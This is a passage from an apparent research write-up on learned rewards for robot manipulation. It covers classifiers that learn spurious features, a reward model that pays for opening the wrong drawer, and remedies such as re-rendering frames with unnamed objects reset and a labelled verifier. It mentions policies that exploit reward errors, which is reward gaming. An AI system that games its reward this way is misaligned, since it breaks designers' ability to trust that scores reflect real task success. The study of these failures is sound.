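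To confirm the cause, the researchers started the policy's practice attempts with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer revealed which attempts were the demonstrator's. A stronger version of the baseline, which also ended attempts before they succeeded, then did much better. In another test, changing the gripper's color in the demonstrations lowered this baseline's performance, even though the researchers randomly varied the brightness and contrast of the training images. Spectral normalization slightly improved standard adversarial imitation, but the method still failed when the extra blocks were present.

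Their remedy gives the classifier examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. The first ten frames of an attempt show almost no task behavior, so anything that separates the demonstrator's early frames from the policy's must be spurious. Let G be the classifier's usual training objective, which is higher when it separates two sets of images better. The new method maximizes

G(demonstrations, policy states) − G(early demonstration frames, early policy frames)

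The second term applies only while the classifier labels at least half of the early frames correctly, so it removes the spurious distinction without rewarding the classifier for reversing it. The method also ends successful attempts early.

With the extra blocks, this method earned about 180 of a possible 200 points, compared with about 30 for the stronger baseline. Without random image changes, the new method earned only about 10, so generic regularization was necessary on this task but not sufficient. The stronger baseline's classifier also scored new human demonstrations below 0.5, while the new method's classifier scored them about as high as its training demonstrations.

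Most of the errors in these experiments were therefore real successes that the classifier scored low, the opposite of the wrong-drawer problem. The argument about features applies to both kinds of error, but the remedy probably won't fix the wrong-drawer problem. Early frames can teach a classifier to ignore the gripper's color, but they don't show which drawer the robot should open. The method also requires the designer to find images that differ only in irrelevant ways, which may be impossible if the scene keeps changing.

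*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead penalizes the classifier for using non-invariant features. It defines spurious features as those that do not generalize outside the training set, so a good fit to that set does not reveal which features are spurious.

### Two rewards that removed the error

Luo and colleagues found two rewards that raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. The first keeps Robometer but changes the images it receives. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the frame again. A wrongly opened upper drawer then looks as it did at the start, so the robot earns nothing for moving it.

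On the starting policy's attempts, the re-rendered reward lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, similar to the results with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer, and succeeded about as often.

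Two control experiments show that the improvement came from resetting the objects. The first rendered the frames again without resetting anything, and wrong-object failures increased on both tasks. The second gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. But the starting policy had moved another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

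The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit each scene, so it cannot directly score practice on a real robot. It also needs a list of the objects named in the instruction. It would not detect when a robot does the wrong thing to the right object, and it could cause classifier errors on tasks where the robot must first move an unnamed obstacle.

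The second reward came from a verifier, a small success classifier trained for one task on outcome labels from the simulator. The drawer verifier used features from the policy's cameras and learned from 384 labelled attempts, 91 of them successes. In the second drawer study, the verifier gave wrong-drawer failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12, so the growth rule predicted that these failures would not increase.

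| Reward, second starting policy | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the verifier's score by Robometer's gave no measurable benefit over the verifier alone, so the improvement came from the labels. The choice of labelled attempts probably mattered too, because 288 of the 384 came from policies at earlier stages of the project. Some of those policies were trained on learned rewards, so the labelled attempts probably included the failures that such training produces. For a new task, an engineer would have to collect and label similar attempts first. A frozen verifier could also still have false positives that a policy would exploit in a longer training run.
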